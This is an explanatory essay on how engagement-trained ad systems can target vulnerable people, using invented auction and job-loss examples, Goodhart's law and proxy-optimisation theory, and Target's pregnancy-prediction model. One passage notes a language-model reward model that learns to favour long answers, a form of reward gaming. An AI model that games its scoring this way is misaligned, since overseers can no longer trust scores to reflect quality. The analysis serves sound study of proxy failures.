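# How ad systems trained on engagement come to target people harmfully

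## How ad systems learn from clicks

Most advertising on social networks reaches people through automated auctions. Each time a person opens an app or scrolls to an ad slot, the platform picks one ad from a very large stock in well under a second. The choice depends largely on how likely the person is to click on the ad, or to buy something after seeing it, which software predicts from records of what people did in the past. An engagement signal is any recorded response that an ad system learns to predict or increase, such as a click, a purchase or a deposit with a bookmaker.

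An ad system trained on engagement can end up concentrating ads on the people they harm, such as by showing gambling offers to someone who cannot stop gambling. This harmful targeting can happen without anyone intending it. The people affected often form a hidden category, a group whose members share something that shows in their behaviour but is not labelled in the data. Following a single ad from the advertiser to a person's screen helps show how a system could find such a group without having a name for it.

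### From the advertiser's settings to the screen

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, divide advertising on Facebook into two phases. In the first, an advertiser, such as a lender promoting a loan app, supplies the text and picture, chooses an audience and states what it will pay. Choosing the audience is called ad targeting. At the time of the study, most advertisers could target people of a certain age in a certain town, or pick from more than one thousand ready-made attributes. They could also upload their customers' names and addresses, or put a tracking pixel (a snippet of code that reports visits back to Facebook) on their website and target the visitors. Facebook could then build a "lookalike" audience of people who resembled those on the list. Lenders had fewer options because Facebook, to settle several lawsuits over discrimination, had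 stopped allowing targeting by age, gender or ZIP code for credit, housing and job ads. It also blocked other attributes that seemed to relate to legally protected groups. But a lender can also leave nearly all of the settings blank and make every adult in the country eligible to see the ad.

The lender also chooses the result it wants. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls this the optimisation goal in *Bidding overview*, its documentation for advertisers. The goal can be link clicks, app installs, purchases on the advertiser's own site or views, among others. Meta uses it to decide who gets the ad. If the lender selects app installs, the ad goes to people who are more likely to install the app.

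Ad delivery is the platform's choice of who sees an ad, among the people the advertiser has permitted. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe the process from inside Meta. When someone is about to scroll to an ad slot, the system gathers the ads it could show that person, narrows them down in several ranking stages and enters the remaining ones in an auction. The early stages have to be quick and rough because there are too many candidates to score each one carefully. Meta (2024) lists the growing number of ads and the tight time limit among the main difficulties for the system that does this first narrowing.

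The lender sees little of the second phase. Facebook's reports show it the number of impressions (times the ad was shown) and clicks, with breakdowns by age, gender and location, but not why the system picked the people who saw the ad.

Ad delivery can skew an audience even when the advertiser's targeting does not. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) collected the ads that 132 paid participants saw on Facebook on desktop, over three months for each person, and sorted about 32,000 of them into categories. Participants particularly disliked deceptive ads, clickbait, content that Facebook prohibits and ads for sensitive products such as gambling or weight loss. Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22% of these problematic ads, so all adults in the United States were eligible to see them, yet some demographic groups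 still saw more of them than others. The panel was small, and because the researchers could not look inside the auction, they had to infer the platform's role by ruling out the advertiser's. Part of the skew may also come from rival advertisers who bid more for some groups than for others, but that competition is also part of delivery, and an individual advertiser has little control over it.

### One auction, worked through

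The auction does not simply go to the highest bidder. In *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy*, a guide for advertisers, the ranking rule is a short sum:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + user value

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a given person will respond to a given ad. Multiplying the two turns a price per result into a value per showing. If a sign-up is worth $30 to the lender and one showing in a thousand leads to a sign-up, a showing is worth three cents. User value is the quality term, which covers factors such as people's experience after the click, actual and predicted reactions to the ad, both positive and negative, and how often the ad has already appeared. Timmaraju and colleagues give the same structure under other names, an "advertiser bid" plus a "quality bid". According to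 Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*, the company ranks ads on its display network by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, but the page gives no formula.

The public descriptions have differed on where the prediction accounts for the individual user. In older documentation that Ali and colleagues quote, Facebook described the estimated action rate as how an ad performs with users in general, and placed the individual's likely interest in the quality term. The current documents are clearer that the prediction changes from one showing to the next. According to Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, the system bids on each impression for the advertiser, high when that impression is likely to produce the result and low when it is not.

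Here is a small auction with invented figures. Three ads compete for one slot, first on Anna's screen and then on Ben's.

| Ad | Bid | Quality term | Estimated rate, Anna | Total value, Anna | Estimated rate, Ben | Total value, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | $8 per purchase | +0.5¢ | 0.5% | 4.5¢ | 0.5% | 4.5¢ |
| Theatre tickets | $1 per click | +1.0¢ | 2% | 3.0¢ | 2% | 3.0¢ |
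| Loan app | $30 per sign-up | −0.5¢ | 0.1% | 2.5¢ | 0.3% | 8.5¢ |

Anna sees the shoe ad and Ben sees the loan app ad, although the lender targeted both of them and bid the same amount for each. Only the estimated action rate for the loan ad differs, at one in a thousand for Anna and three in a thousand for Ben. Ben may have been comparing interest rates for a new kitchen, or he may have missed two rent payments and be spending his nights reading about debt, but the sum is 8.5 cents in both cases.

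The loan app's ad outranks the shoe ad once its estimated rate passes one in six hundred, so a small change in a prediction can change which ad a person sees. The quality term has little effect in this example. It would have to fall below −4.5 cents, nine times the penalty in the table, to keep the loan ad off Ben's screen. Real auctions are more complicated, since platforms also spread each advertiser's budget over time and avoid showing a person the same advertiser's ads in quick succession.

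### How the system learns the estimated action rate

Each time an ad system shows an ad, it adds a row to a log. The row contains what the system had on record about the person, the ad and the moment, plus a label that is 1 if the desired action followed and 0 if it did not. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, or internal numbers, until its predictions fit the labels as well as possible.

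The usual penalty for a bad fit is the log loss. If the model gave a probability p, the loss is −ln(p) when the person responded and −ln(1 − p) when the person did not. A prediction of 2% gives a loss of 3.9 if the person clicks and 0.02 if they don't. Over many rows, the average loss is lowest when the predictions match the real frequencies, so about 2% of showings with a 2% prediction lead to a click. Meta's engineers track a related figure, normalised entropy, which divides the model's average loss by the average loss from predicting the overall click rate for everyone. A lower value means the model is better at telling likely responders from unlikely ones.

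This penalty does not depend on why a person responded. A click out of idle curiosity and a click out of desperation are both recorded as a 1. If people in some private situation click more often on a certain kind of ad, a model that distinguishes them from everyone else has a lower loss, so training pushes the model in that direction. This can happen without anyone naming the situation. The model's predictions also influence who sees which ad, and therefore what data the model learns from next, which creates a feedback loop.

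The inputs to click models have changed a good deal since the 2010s, when engineers typically built them by hand. An engineer would decide that "clicked on a sports ad in the past week" might be useful, compute it for every user and feed it to a fairly simple model. A common choice was logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. If a combination of two inputs mattered, an engineer usually had to think of it and add it.

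Meta has since moved towards the methods behind large language models. Its central model for ads is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, which Meta (2025) describes as learning from people's responses to ads and from their ordinary activity on the apps. Its inputs include age, location, the format and content of the ad, and a long history of what each person has viewed, clicked on and interacted with. Clicks and purchases are rare among the billions of daily interactions with ads, which is one reason Meta uses so much other data. Meta uses GEM to train hundreds of smaller models, which rank the ads people see. What GEM learns from video ads on Instagram can improve predictions for the Facebook feed.

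*From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (Meta, 2026) describes a design with two stages. First, a large model condenses a person's history, which can run to thousands of events, into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the behaviour. It does this in advance, without reference to any particular ad. When an ad slot comes up, a faster model combines the stored embedding with fresh signals and the ads on offer, and weighs the person's past actions against each ad it scores. Engineers no longer have to specify which combinations of behaviour matter, because the model learns them from the data.

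The scale is also new. GEM has trillions of parameters in its lookup tables, which hold numbers for individual users, ads and other items, and billions more in the rest of the network, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). It still predicts the rate of clicks and the rate of conversions (purchases, sign-ups and other results that advertisers want). Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model, which has about a trillion parameters, can now rank ads live, with a delay on the order of a tenth of a second. Meta (2026) reports that since the model's launch on Instagram in late 2025, it has raised conversions by 3% and the click-through rate by 5% among the users who got it. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only those users.

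Meta found that predictions keep improving as histories get longer, with no sign yet of a limit, and that a mixture of views, clicks and purchases works better than a history of one kind of action. Both findings matter for hidden categories, because a pregnancy or a bereavement probably shows up as many small changes in different kinds of behaviour. With the older design, an engineer could read the list of inputs, notice one about maternity clothes and remove it. A stored embedding has no such labelled input, and it is much harder to say what any one of its numbers means. But even a small model, such as a logistic regression with a handful of innocent-looking inputs, can separate people in a hidden category from everyone else.

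### What a click stands in for

A click is a proxy, or measurable substitute, for three different goals at once. Nobody in this system wants clicks for their own sake. In this subject, "proxy" can also mean a measurable substitute for something people cannot see.

The platform's goal is revenue. An advertiser can pay per impression while asking the platform to optimize for app installs, as Meta's bidding documentation explains, so the platform's income depends on whether advertisers find the results worth the money and come back. Clicks and conversions are fairly good proxies for this goal.

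The advertiser wants sales that it would not have made without the ad. Many people click and never buy, so an advertiser can make purchases the optimisation goal instead of clicks. But a log of purchases still includes those of people who would have bought anyway.

The user's benefit is the hardest of the three to find in the data. The ranking rule represents it with the quality term, and some of the inputs to that term do reflect bad experiences, such as negative reactions to an ad. But a person with a gambling problem may click on a betting ad rather than react negatively to it, and the click then counts in the ad's favour. Meta presents better prediction as good for both people and advertisers, and in many cases it surely is, as when Anna wanted running shoes and found some. However, the improvements Meta reports for its new models are in clicks and conversions. If Ben takes out a loan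 he cannot repay, the platform still collects its fee, the lender gains a customer, and the system records the ad as a success.

### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is known generally as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". More loosely, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it strongly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

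- *Regressional*: the proxy and the goal match only imperfectly, so that choosing the highest scores also chooses the largest mismatches. A bank that shows its savings ad to the people with the highest click rates will reach many who tap on everything, and it will open fewer accounts than the clicks suggested.
- *Extremal*: the proxy and the goal go together over the ordinary range and come apart at the extremes. For most customers of a bookmaker, more frequent deposits may mean more enjoyment, but for someone who deposits ten times a night they may mean that he has lost control.
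- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together without the one bringing about the other, so that raising the proxy leaves the goal where it was. People who click on shoe ads buy more shoes because they were already looking for shoes, and a brighter button on the ad will get more clicks without selling more shoes.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with a different aim manipulates the proxy. A fraudster who puts a celebrity's face on a fake investment ad can earn a high estimated action rate, and with it a better place in the auction.

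The damage from the mismatch depends on the shape of its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes this with a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. For ads, M could be a person's inclination to click, G the benefit they would get from the product, and ξ everything else that makes people click, including compulsion and distress.

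If the benefit G and the discrepancy ξ are independent, have equal variance and both follow a bell curve centered on zero, the expected benefit for a person with score M is M/2, so picking people with higher scores still helps. But ξ may instead have a heavy tail, with a few people having enormous discrepancies. If that tail is a power law thicker than the tail of G, M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M, and past a certain point, selecting harder on M makes the outcome worse. Whether clicks on any real category of ad behave like this is an empirical question. It seems plausible for gambling or high-cost credit, where a small number of people may respond far more than everyone else for reasons that have little to do with benefit.

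This kind of failure is also hard to predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that, in the extremal case, behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up, so good results in the ordinary range are poor evidence about the extremes.

Goodhart's law describes a measure that stops tracking its goal, so whether it applies depends on whose goal is meant. When Ben signs up for his loan, the click fails as a measure of his benefit but still works well as a measure of the platform's revenue. Harmful targeting can therefore persist in a system that works as its operators intended, and a company that checks only whether clicks still predict income will not detect the harm.

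### Predicting a response, causing it and explaining it

An estimated action rate is the estimated probability that a person will respond when shown an ad. It does not show that the ad will cause the response, or that the system has grasped something about the person's motives. Each of those claims requires different evidence.

A model can learn to make predictions from the log alone. Suppose 8% of a shop's regular customers buy something after seeing its ad, compared with 3% of its occasional customers. A model trained on purchases will rank the regulars higher, which is correct as a prediction of who will buy after seeing the ad.

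Now suppose that without the ad 7% of the regulars would have bought anyway, and 1% of the occasional customers. Uplift is the difference that showing an ad makes to a person's behaviour, compared with not showing it. Here it is one percentage point for the regulars and two for the occasional customers. A thousand showings to regulars produce eighty recorded purchases, of which the ad caused ten. A thousand showings to occasional customers produce thirty, of which it caused twenty. The system in this example gives priority to the people on whom the ad has less effect, which is an instance of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The mistake can't be detected from the log, which has no record of what the same person would have done without the ad. Detecting it requires withholding the ad from a random part of the audience and comparing the two groups. Meta's reported gains call for the same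 caution, because a rise in conversions after a change of ranking model does not by itself show how many of those purchases the ads caused.

A related problem occurs in training language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a scoring model that learns to favour long answers, because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for a high score then yields answers that are longer but no better, so length stops being a good predictor of quality.

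Even a good experiment leaves open the third question, which is why the ad has the effect it does. A betting offer might raise deposits by two percentage points among people who enjoy football and had not heard of the firm, and by the same amount among people trying to win back last week's losses. The two cases differ greatly in harm, but distinguishing them takes other evidence, such as interviews, bank records, or whether the person later asks the bookmaker to close the account. A platform does not always need a full explanation before it acts, since it could measure some of these outcomes directly and stop showing the ad to groups who fare badly. But it would have to collect that data first, and a model can be trained on clicks and deposits without it.

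## A worked example: a click model finds a life event nobody named

This example and its figures are invented. A platform has 100,000 users, and 1,000 of them have just lost a job. A lender makes everyone eligible to see its ad for a costly loan. The newly jobless click on the ad 10% of the time, compared with 1% for everyone else.

Neither the platform nor the lender has any record of who lost a job, but the platform logs two habits that have no obvious link to loans. Among the newly jobless, 80% suddenly use the app more on weekday mornings, compared with 5% of everyone else, and 75% show a new interest in second-hand listings, compared with 4%.

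Two assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. First, the habits are independent within each group, so a newly jobless person who is online in the mornings is just as likely as any other newly jobless person to browse second-hand goods. Second, the habits predict clicks only because they predict job loss, so a person with a job clicks 1% of the time whatever their habits.

### How the model finds the group

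Suppose the system first shows the ad once to every user. The log then has 100,000 rows and about 1,090 clicks, 100 from the newly jobless and 990 from everyone else. The two habits divide the users as follows:

| Habits | People | Newly jobless (not in the log) | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 798 | 600 | 7.8% |
| Weekday mornings only | 4,952 | 200 | 1.4% |
| Second-hand listings only | 3,912 | 150 | 1.3% |
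| Neither | 90,338 | 50 | 1.0% |

In the log, 798 people click almost eight times as often as most users. Training therefore pushes the model to predict a higher rate for them, which is enough to find the hidden category. Using both habits lowers the average log loss by only about 1.3%, because these people make up less than 1% of the rows. An engineer who tracks just the average would see a routine improvement.

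Even a logistic regression with no term for the combination of habits would rank the 798 people first, although its estimate of their click rate, about 4%, would be too low.

Bayes' rule gives the share of newly jobless people at each stage. Before the model uses any habit, the odds that a given user has just lost a job are 1 to 99. Weekday-morning use is 16 times as common among the newly jobless as among other users (80% against 5%), which raises the odds to 16 to 99, a share of 13.9%. An interest in second-hand listings is 18.75 times as common (75% against 4%), which raises the odds to 300 to 99, a share of 75.2%.

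Multiplying the ratios is valid only because the habits are independent within each group. If the two habits were one behaviour that the platform logged twice, the share would stay at 13.9%. Many weak signals can also add up to strong evidence. If someone shows ten independent habits, each only twice as common among the newly jobless, the odds that they are newly jobless are 1,024 to 99, a probability of 91%. Real habits overlap, so a real model would gain less from each one, but it would also have far more than ten to use.

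The habits serve as proxies for the unseen job loss, though no engineer chose them for that purpose.

### From more clicks to more harm

Now suppose a click costs a newly jobless person $20 on average, because some who click take out a loan they cannot repay, and benefits anyone else by $5. If the model uses no habit, 1,000 views reach 10 newly jobless people and 990 others. The 10 produce one click, which costs them $20. The 990 produce 9.9 clicks, worth $49.50. That makes 10.9 clicks and a net benefit of $29.50.

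If the model shows the ad only to people with the weekday-morning habit, 1,000 views reach 139 newly jobless people and 861 others. The newly jobless people produce 13.9 clicks at −$20 each and the others produce 8.6 clicks at +$5 each, for a total of −$235. If the model shows the ad only to people with both habits, 1,000 views reach 752 newly jobless people, who produce 75.2 clicks, and 248 others, who produce 2.5, for a total of −$1,491.

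| The model uses | Newly jobless share of audience | Clicks per 1,000 views | Total benefit per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| No habit | 1% | 10.9 | +$30 |
| Weekday mornings | 13.9% | 22.5 | −$235 |
| Both habits | 75.2% | 77.7 | −$1,491 |

If q is the newly jobless share of the audience, both results follow straight lines:

clicks per 1,000 views = 10 + 90q

benefit per 1,000 views = $50 − $2,050q

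The benefit reaches zero when q is about 2.4%, roughly two and a half times the normal share of newly jobless people. Sharper selection also lowers the amount a click must cost a newly jobless person before the ad does net harm. With no selection, that threshold is $49.50. It falls to $3.09 when the audience is selected on one habit and to 17 cents when it is selected on both.

The figures are per view, and the total harm also depends on where the lender spends its budget. If each of the 798 people saw the ad once and nobody else saw it, 60 newly jobless people would click, fewer than the 100 who clicked when everyone saw it. But a platform with 12.5 million users would have about 100,000 people with both habits. A lender that bought one view from each of them would reach about 75,000 newly jobless people, instead of the 1,000 it would reach by buying 100,000 views at random.

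### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

The click, in turn, is a proxy for the goal of benefiting the user. In the unselected audience it seems fairly good, since about 91% of clicks come from people who gain and the average click is worth $2.71. But among people with both habits, the average click is worth −$19.20.

This example is closest to the extremal variant, one of the four variants of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant describe one form of it as a "change in regime", in which a relationship that held where people observed it fails in the region that selection moves into. The fit isn't perfect, because in this example benefit falls from the first step of selection, well before the click rate becomes extreme.

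They attribute this to an "ignored shared cause", which means assuming that the measure is directly connected to the goal when a third factor drives both. Here job loss raises clicks and also makes each click harmful. Among people who have lost a job, a higher score doesn't help predict benefit, and the same is true among people who haven't. Selecting for high scores affects benefit almost entirely by raising the proportion of people who have lost a job.

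The example is not mainly regressional, since in that variant's basic model the people with the highest scores still benefit more than average, though less than their scores suggest. It is not causal either, because the system changes who sees the ad without altering the link between clicking and benefit. Nor is it adversarial, because the lender has not tried to manipulate the score. A lender that learned to write ads for frightened people would add that problem.

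### The feedback loop

So far the model has learned from a log in which everyone saw the ad once. After it starts to choose the audience, it gets new rows only from the people it chose. *Exploration in Online Advertising Systems with Deep Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020) describes this problem in ad auctions, where the model is regularly retrained on recent data that its own ranking largely determined. Ads that it scores low rarely appear, so its predictions for them stay poor. *Exploration with Model Uncertainty at Extreme Scale in Real-Time Bidding* (2022) points out a similar problem for a firm that buys ad slots in real-time auctions, which gets click data only from the auctions it wins. According to *Adversarial Gradient Driven Exploration for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2021), this feedback loop gradually amplifies the initial bias in who sees which ads.

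Suppose the loan ad now goes only to the 798 people with both habits. Then a cold spell breaks the boilers of 1,000 homeowners, who would click on the ad 12% of the time and gain $5 from each click. The model, trained on the old log, still predicts that they will click 1% of the time. It therefore never shows them the ad, and never collects the data that would correct the prediction.

Exploration means showing some ads to people the model would not have picked, to learn how they respond. If the platform shows the ad 10,000 times at random, about 100 of those views reach the homeowners and produce about 12 clicks. The old prediction implied one, so the difference is enough to reveal the error. But the 10,000 random views earn only about 120 clicks in total, instead of the 780 the model's picks would earn, so the lender loses about 660 clicks. *Modeling and Simultaneously Removing Bias via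 Adversarial Neural Networks* (2018) describes a large random sample as the ideal training data for search ads, but too expensive in practice.

More efficient methods explore mainly where the model is least certain. *Deep Bayesian Bandits* (2020) treats ad selection as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner chooses one option at a time and sees only that option's result. Its system draws each ad's click rate at random from the range consistent with the data, so an ad with little history occasionally gets a high draw and a chance to appear. The method produced a gain in simulation and in a test on live traffic.

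Exploration corrects the estimates of who clicks, and in this case it also helps users. The homeowners click 12% of the time, compared with 7.8% for the group with both habits, so the system shows them the ad instead, and 1,000 views now bring a benefit of $600. But this benefit is luck, because the system still ranks people by clicks, and once the homeowners have fixed their boilers, it goes back to showing the ad to the newly jobless. Exploration can also cause the harm in the first place, since the model was able to find the newly jobless because the system had shown the ad to everyone for a period.

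### Two stories with the same clicks

The figure of −$20 was an assumption. Suppose instead that the loan carries people through to their next pay cheque, so they keep their homes, and a click is worth +$20 to someone who has just lost a job. With everything else unchanged, the total benefit per 1,000 views is about $70 with no habit, $321 with one and $1,516 with both. Whether the same optimisation does serious harm or a lot of good therefore depends on how the loan affects people who have just lost a job.

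The log is identical in both. The newly jobless click 10% of the time whether the loan rescues them or ruins them, so any sequence of views and clicks is exactly as probable under one story as under the other. Bayes' rule can be written as:

odds of harm after seeing the log = odds of harm before × (probability of the log if the loan harms ÷ probability of the log if it helps)

The ratio in brackets is 1 however many rows the log has. More clicks, a larger model or more exploration cannot change the odds. Randomly withholding the ad doesn't help either if clicks are the only outcome anyone measures.

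Other kinds of engagement data are ambiguous in the same way. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) models how people move down a page of search results, and finds that a user who stops at a given depth may have found something good or given up on a bad page. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) measures whether a chatbot's users come back within six hours, and notes that they may return because the assistant was useful or because it was not. The paper therefore uses return rates only to decide which versions of the chatbot get scarce test traffic, and rejects them as a measure of welfare or a reason to launch.

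*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) notes a more general result. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. We could get around this by assuming that people click only on what is good for them. Clicks would then reveal benefit, but that conclusion would come from the assumption rather than the data, and the assumption is least convincing for people in distress.

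### Optimising an incomplete proxy

The example shows that optimising clicks can cause harm. A stronger claim is that harm must follow whenever the measure being optimised leaves out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a model with four main assumptions.

- A state of the world is a list of L numbers, or attributes, and people always want more of each.
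- The attributes draw on limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
- The system has a fixed proxy that counts only some of the attributes and rises with each of them.
- The system keeps improving the proxy until it gets as close as possible to the highest value that the resources allow.

If the process settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

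One of the paper's illustrations is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and zero diversity and community well-being, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's own simulation of this case, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

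Their main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility you choose, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. (In mathematical terms, the set of possible states that are at least that good is compact.) Diminishing returns on every attribute, along with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below the level you chose, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough.

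Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the ignored attribute may reach its minimum before much harm is done. In Neth's example, the value of the world is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. If both start at 2, optimisation ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0, a slight improvement. If both start at 3, it ends in the same place, a clear loss. The condition is too strong because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can fail in those cases too.

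Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute the proxy ignores is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. If it holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves things worse than they were at the start.

Advertising fits these assumptions only partly. Clicks leave out what happens to borrowers, and slots are scarce, so a loan ad displaces one for theatre tickets. But platforms revise their ranking rules, and rival bids, limited budgets and imperfect information keep them from fully maximising clicks. In the example, both habits together bring 77.7 clicks per 1,000 views, while a perfect detector of job loss would bring 100. The theorem about unlimited loss also does not apply, because the benefit cannot fall below −$2,000 per 1,000 views, its value if every viewer had just lost a job. Actual Balance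 is a better match, since −$2,000 is far below the +$30 for an unselected audience.

The assumption about trade-offs is the most doubtful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a conflict between what the proxy measures and what it leaves out, but in advertising, people dispute whether that conflict exists. If the loan helps people, clicks and well-being rise together, and the theorem gives no reason to expect harm. So the theorem can't replace evidence about the loan's effects.

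The remedies have a similar limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system can safely optimise an incomplete proxy if it holds the ignored attributes constant. People can also keep the optimisation safe by regularly changing the proxy to cover whatever matters most at that point, as long as the system wastes nothing and does not move too fast. Neth objects that this requires measuring things that were too hard to measure originally, and suggests stopping when things get worse. But stopping also requires some sign that things are getting worse, and the lender's click log contains none.

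### When strong optimisation does no harm

Other work asks how far the damage depends on the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, also start from M = G + ξ (measure = goal + discrepancy). They then consider only cases where M exceeds some threshold m, and raise m. They distinguish four outcomes:

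- *No Goodhart*: M stays informative and G rises to its maximum.
- *Benign*: M becomes less and less informative about G, but G still rises to its maximum.
- *Weak*: the expected value of G stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: G falls to its minimum.

Earlier work, including *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, assumed that G and ξ were independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. If G and ξ both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances a and b and covariance c, then for a high threshold m the expected goal is approximately

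(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c) × m

They show that the outcome is benign whenever the goal's variance, a, is greater than the discrepancy's variance, b, because the covariance between the measure and the goal, a + c, cannot then be negative. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1, the expected goal rises one for one with the threshold. If b is greater than a, the covariance can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the same formula gives an expected goal of −m/4, which falls as the measure rises.

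For advertising, this means that selecting strongly for clicks is harmless in the bell-curve case if people who click more also tend to benefit more. The job-loss example fails this test because the people who click more tend to benefit less. However, the test is for a bell curve, and the example has two sharply different groups.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also finds that heavy tails can turn further optimisation from useless to harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi complicate this with a case where the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, as it might be if the most desperate people clicked the most. The expected goal then falls towards zero as the threshold rises, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing how the discrepancy is related to the goal, as well as the shape of the tail. They acknowledge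 that in practice nobody observes the discrepancy or the goal directly.

A proxy can also be right almost everywhere and still fail. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever harder drives the true value to its minimum. Their example is an automated railway junction with four possible settings. The system scores three of them as its designers would, but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. In the job-loss case, a click is a good sign for 99% of users, but optimising for clicks steers the system towards the other 1%. Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy can pass very strict tests of similarity to the true value and still be catastrophic. They stress that this doesn't show such proxies are likely, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. The job-loss example is less reassuring, because the 1%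 for whom a click is a bad sign are also the people who click most.

Even a ranking that accurately accounts for everything that matters can target people harmfully if it gives users' welfare too little weight to change who sees the ad. Suppose the lender bids $1 per click and the platform adds a term for users' benefit to the ranking. People with both habits still come first unless the platform counts each dollar of benefit or harm as at least 4.4 cents. If the lender bids $10, that minimum rises to 44 cents.

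### Changing one number

The net harm in the example disappears if the newly jobless click 1% of the time, like everyone else. A click still costs them $20, and the two habits still identify them as well as before. But the habits no longer predict clicks, so the model doesn't learn to use them. The audience stays at 1% newly jobless, and 1,000 views bring a net benefit of $47.50. If the newly jobless clicked less often than other people, the model would show them the ad less often.

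A small difference in the other direction brings the harm back. If the newly jobless click 1.1% of the time and the system still selects people with both habits, 1,000 views bring 10.8 clicks instead of 10.0, and the benefit falls to −$153. In practice, an advantage this small might be indistinguishable from noise or have no effect on the auction. A system with more data and more precise predictions could act on it.

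## Target's pregnancy score

In the early 2000s, the US retailer Target set out to identify pregnant customers from what they bought. Target's staff chose the group in advance, whereas the click model in the job-loss example found a group that nobody had named. Most of the public evidence comes from *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a New York Times Magazine article that draws on interviews with Andrew Pole, the statistician who built the model. Target later told Pole to stop talking to Duhigg and declined to give interviews itself. When Duhigg sent the company a summary of his reporting, it replied that almost all of his statements "contain inaccurate information", but would not say which. It added that it complied with all federal and state laws, including those on health information.

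### Why a pregnancy is valuable to a shop

Pole had just joined Target in 2002 when two colleagues from marketing asked if he could work out that a customer was pregnant, "even if she didn't want us to know". They were interested in pregnancy because it changes established shopping habits, which advertising rarely does. Most people bought groceries in one place and toys in another, and went to Target only for a few things, such as cleaning products, even though Target sold nearly all of these things.

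Duhigg traces this idea to research in the 1980s led by Alan Andreasen of UCLA, probably *Life Status Changes and Changes in Consumer Preferences and Satisfaction* (Andreasen, 1984). Shoppers chose soap and toilet paper with almost no thought, so promotions had little effect. But a major life event made their habits easier to change. People who married were more likely to switch coffee brands, and people who moved house were more likely to switch cereals. Andreasen described customers at such moments as "vulnerable to intervention by marketers".

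In Duhigg's account, a baby's arrival matters more to retailers than any other life event, because exhausted parents need many new things at once. Pole expected that parents who came to Target for nappies would also pick up orange juice and cereal, and might keep coming back for years. Birth records are usually public, so many companies send offers as soon as a baby is born. Target wanted to reach women earlier, in the second trimester, when most of them start buying maternity clothes and prenatal vitamins and other retailers don't yet know they are pregnant.

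Target therefore used pregnancy as a proxy for the years of spending it wanted. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reprints a passage by Eric Siegel, founder of the conference series Predictive Analytics World. Siegel found the project unusual because marketing models normally predict buying, whereas this one predicted a condition that leads to buying.

### From the baby registry to a due date

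To learn what pregnant customers buy, Pole used Target's baby-shower registry, where women had volunteered their due dates. Target could look up their purchases because it gave each shopper a code, the Guest ID, whenever possible. It linked this code to anything the person bought with a credit card or coupon, and to refunds, helpline calls, opened emails and website visits. It also linked the code to details such as age and estimated salary. Target declined to say what demographic data it collected or bought.

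Pole and his colleagues looked at what the women on the registry bought at each stage of pregnancy. In the first 20 weeks, many stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc. Around the start of the second trimester, they bought more unscented lotion. A sudden run of scent-free soap, very large bags of cotton balls, hand sanitiser and washcloths suggested that the birth was close.

Target could not observe pregnancies directly, so Pole combined purchases of about 25 products into a "pregnancy prediction" score for each shopper. Each product alone was weak evidence, since plenty of people who aren't pregnant buy lotion. Because purchases change as a pregnancy goes on, he could also estimate the due date to within a small window, and Target could time its coupons to the stage of pregnancy.

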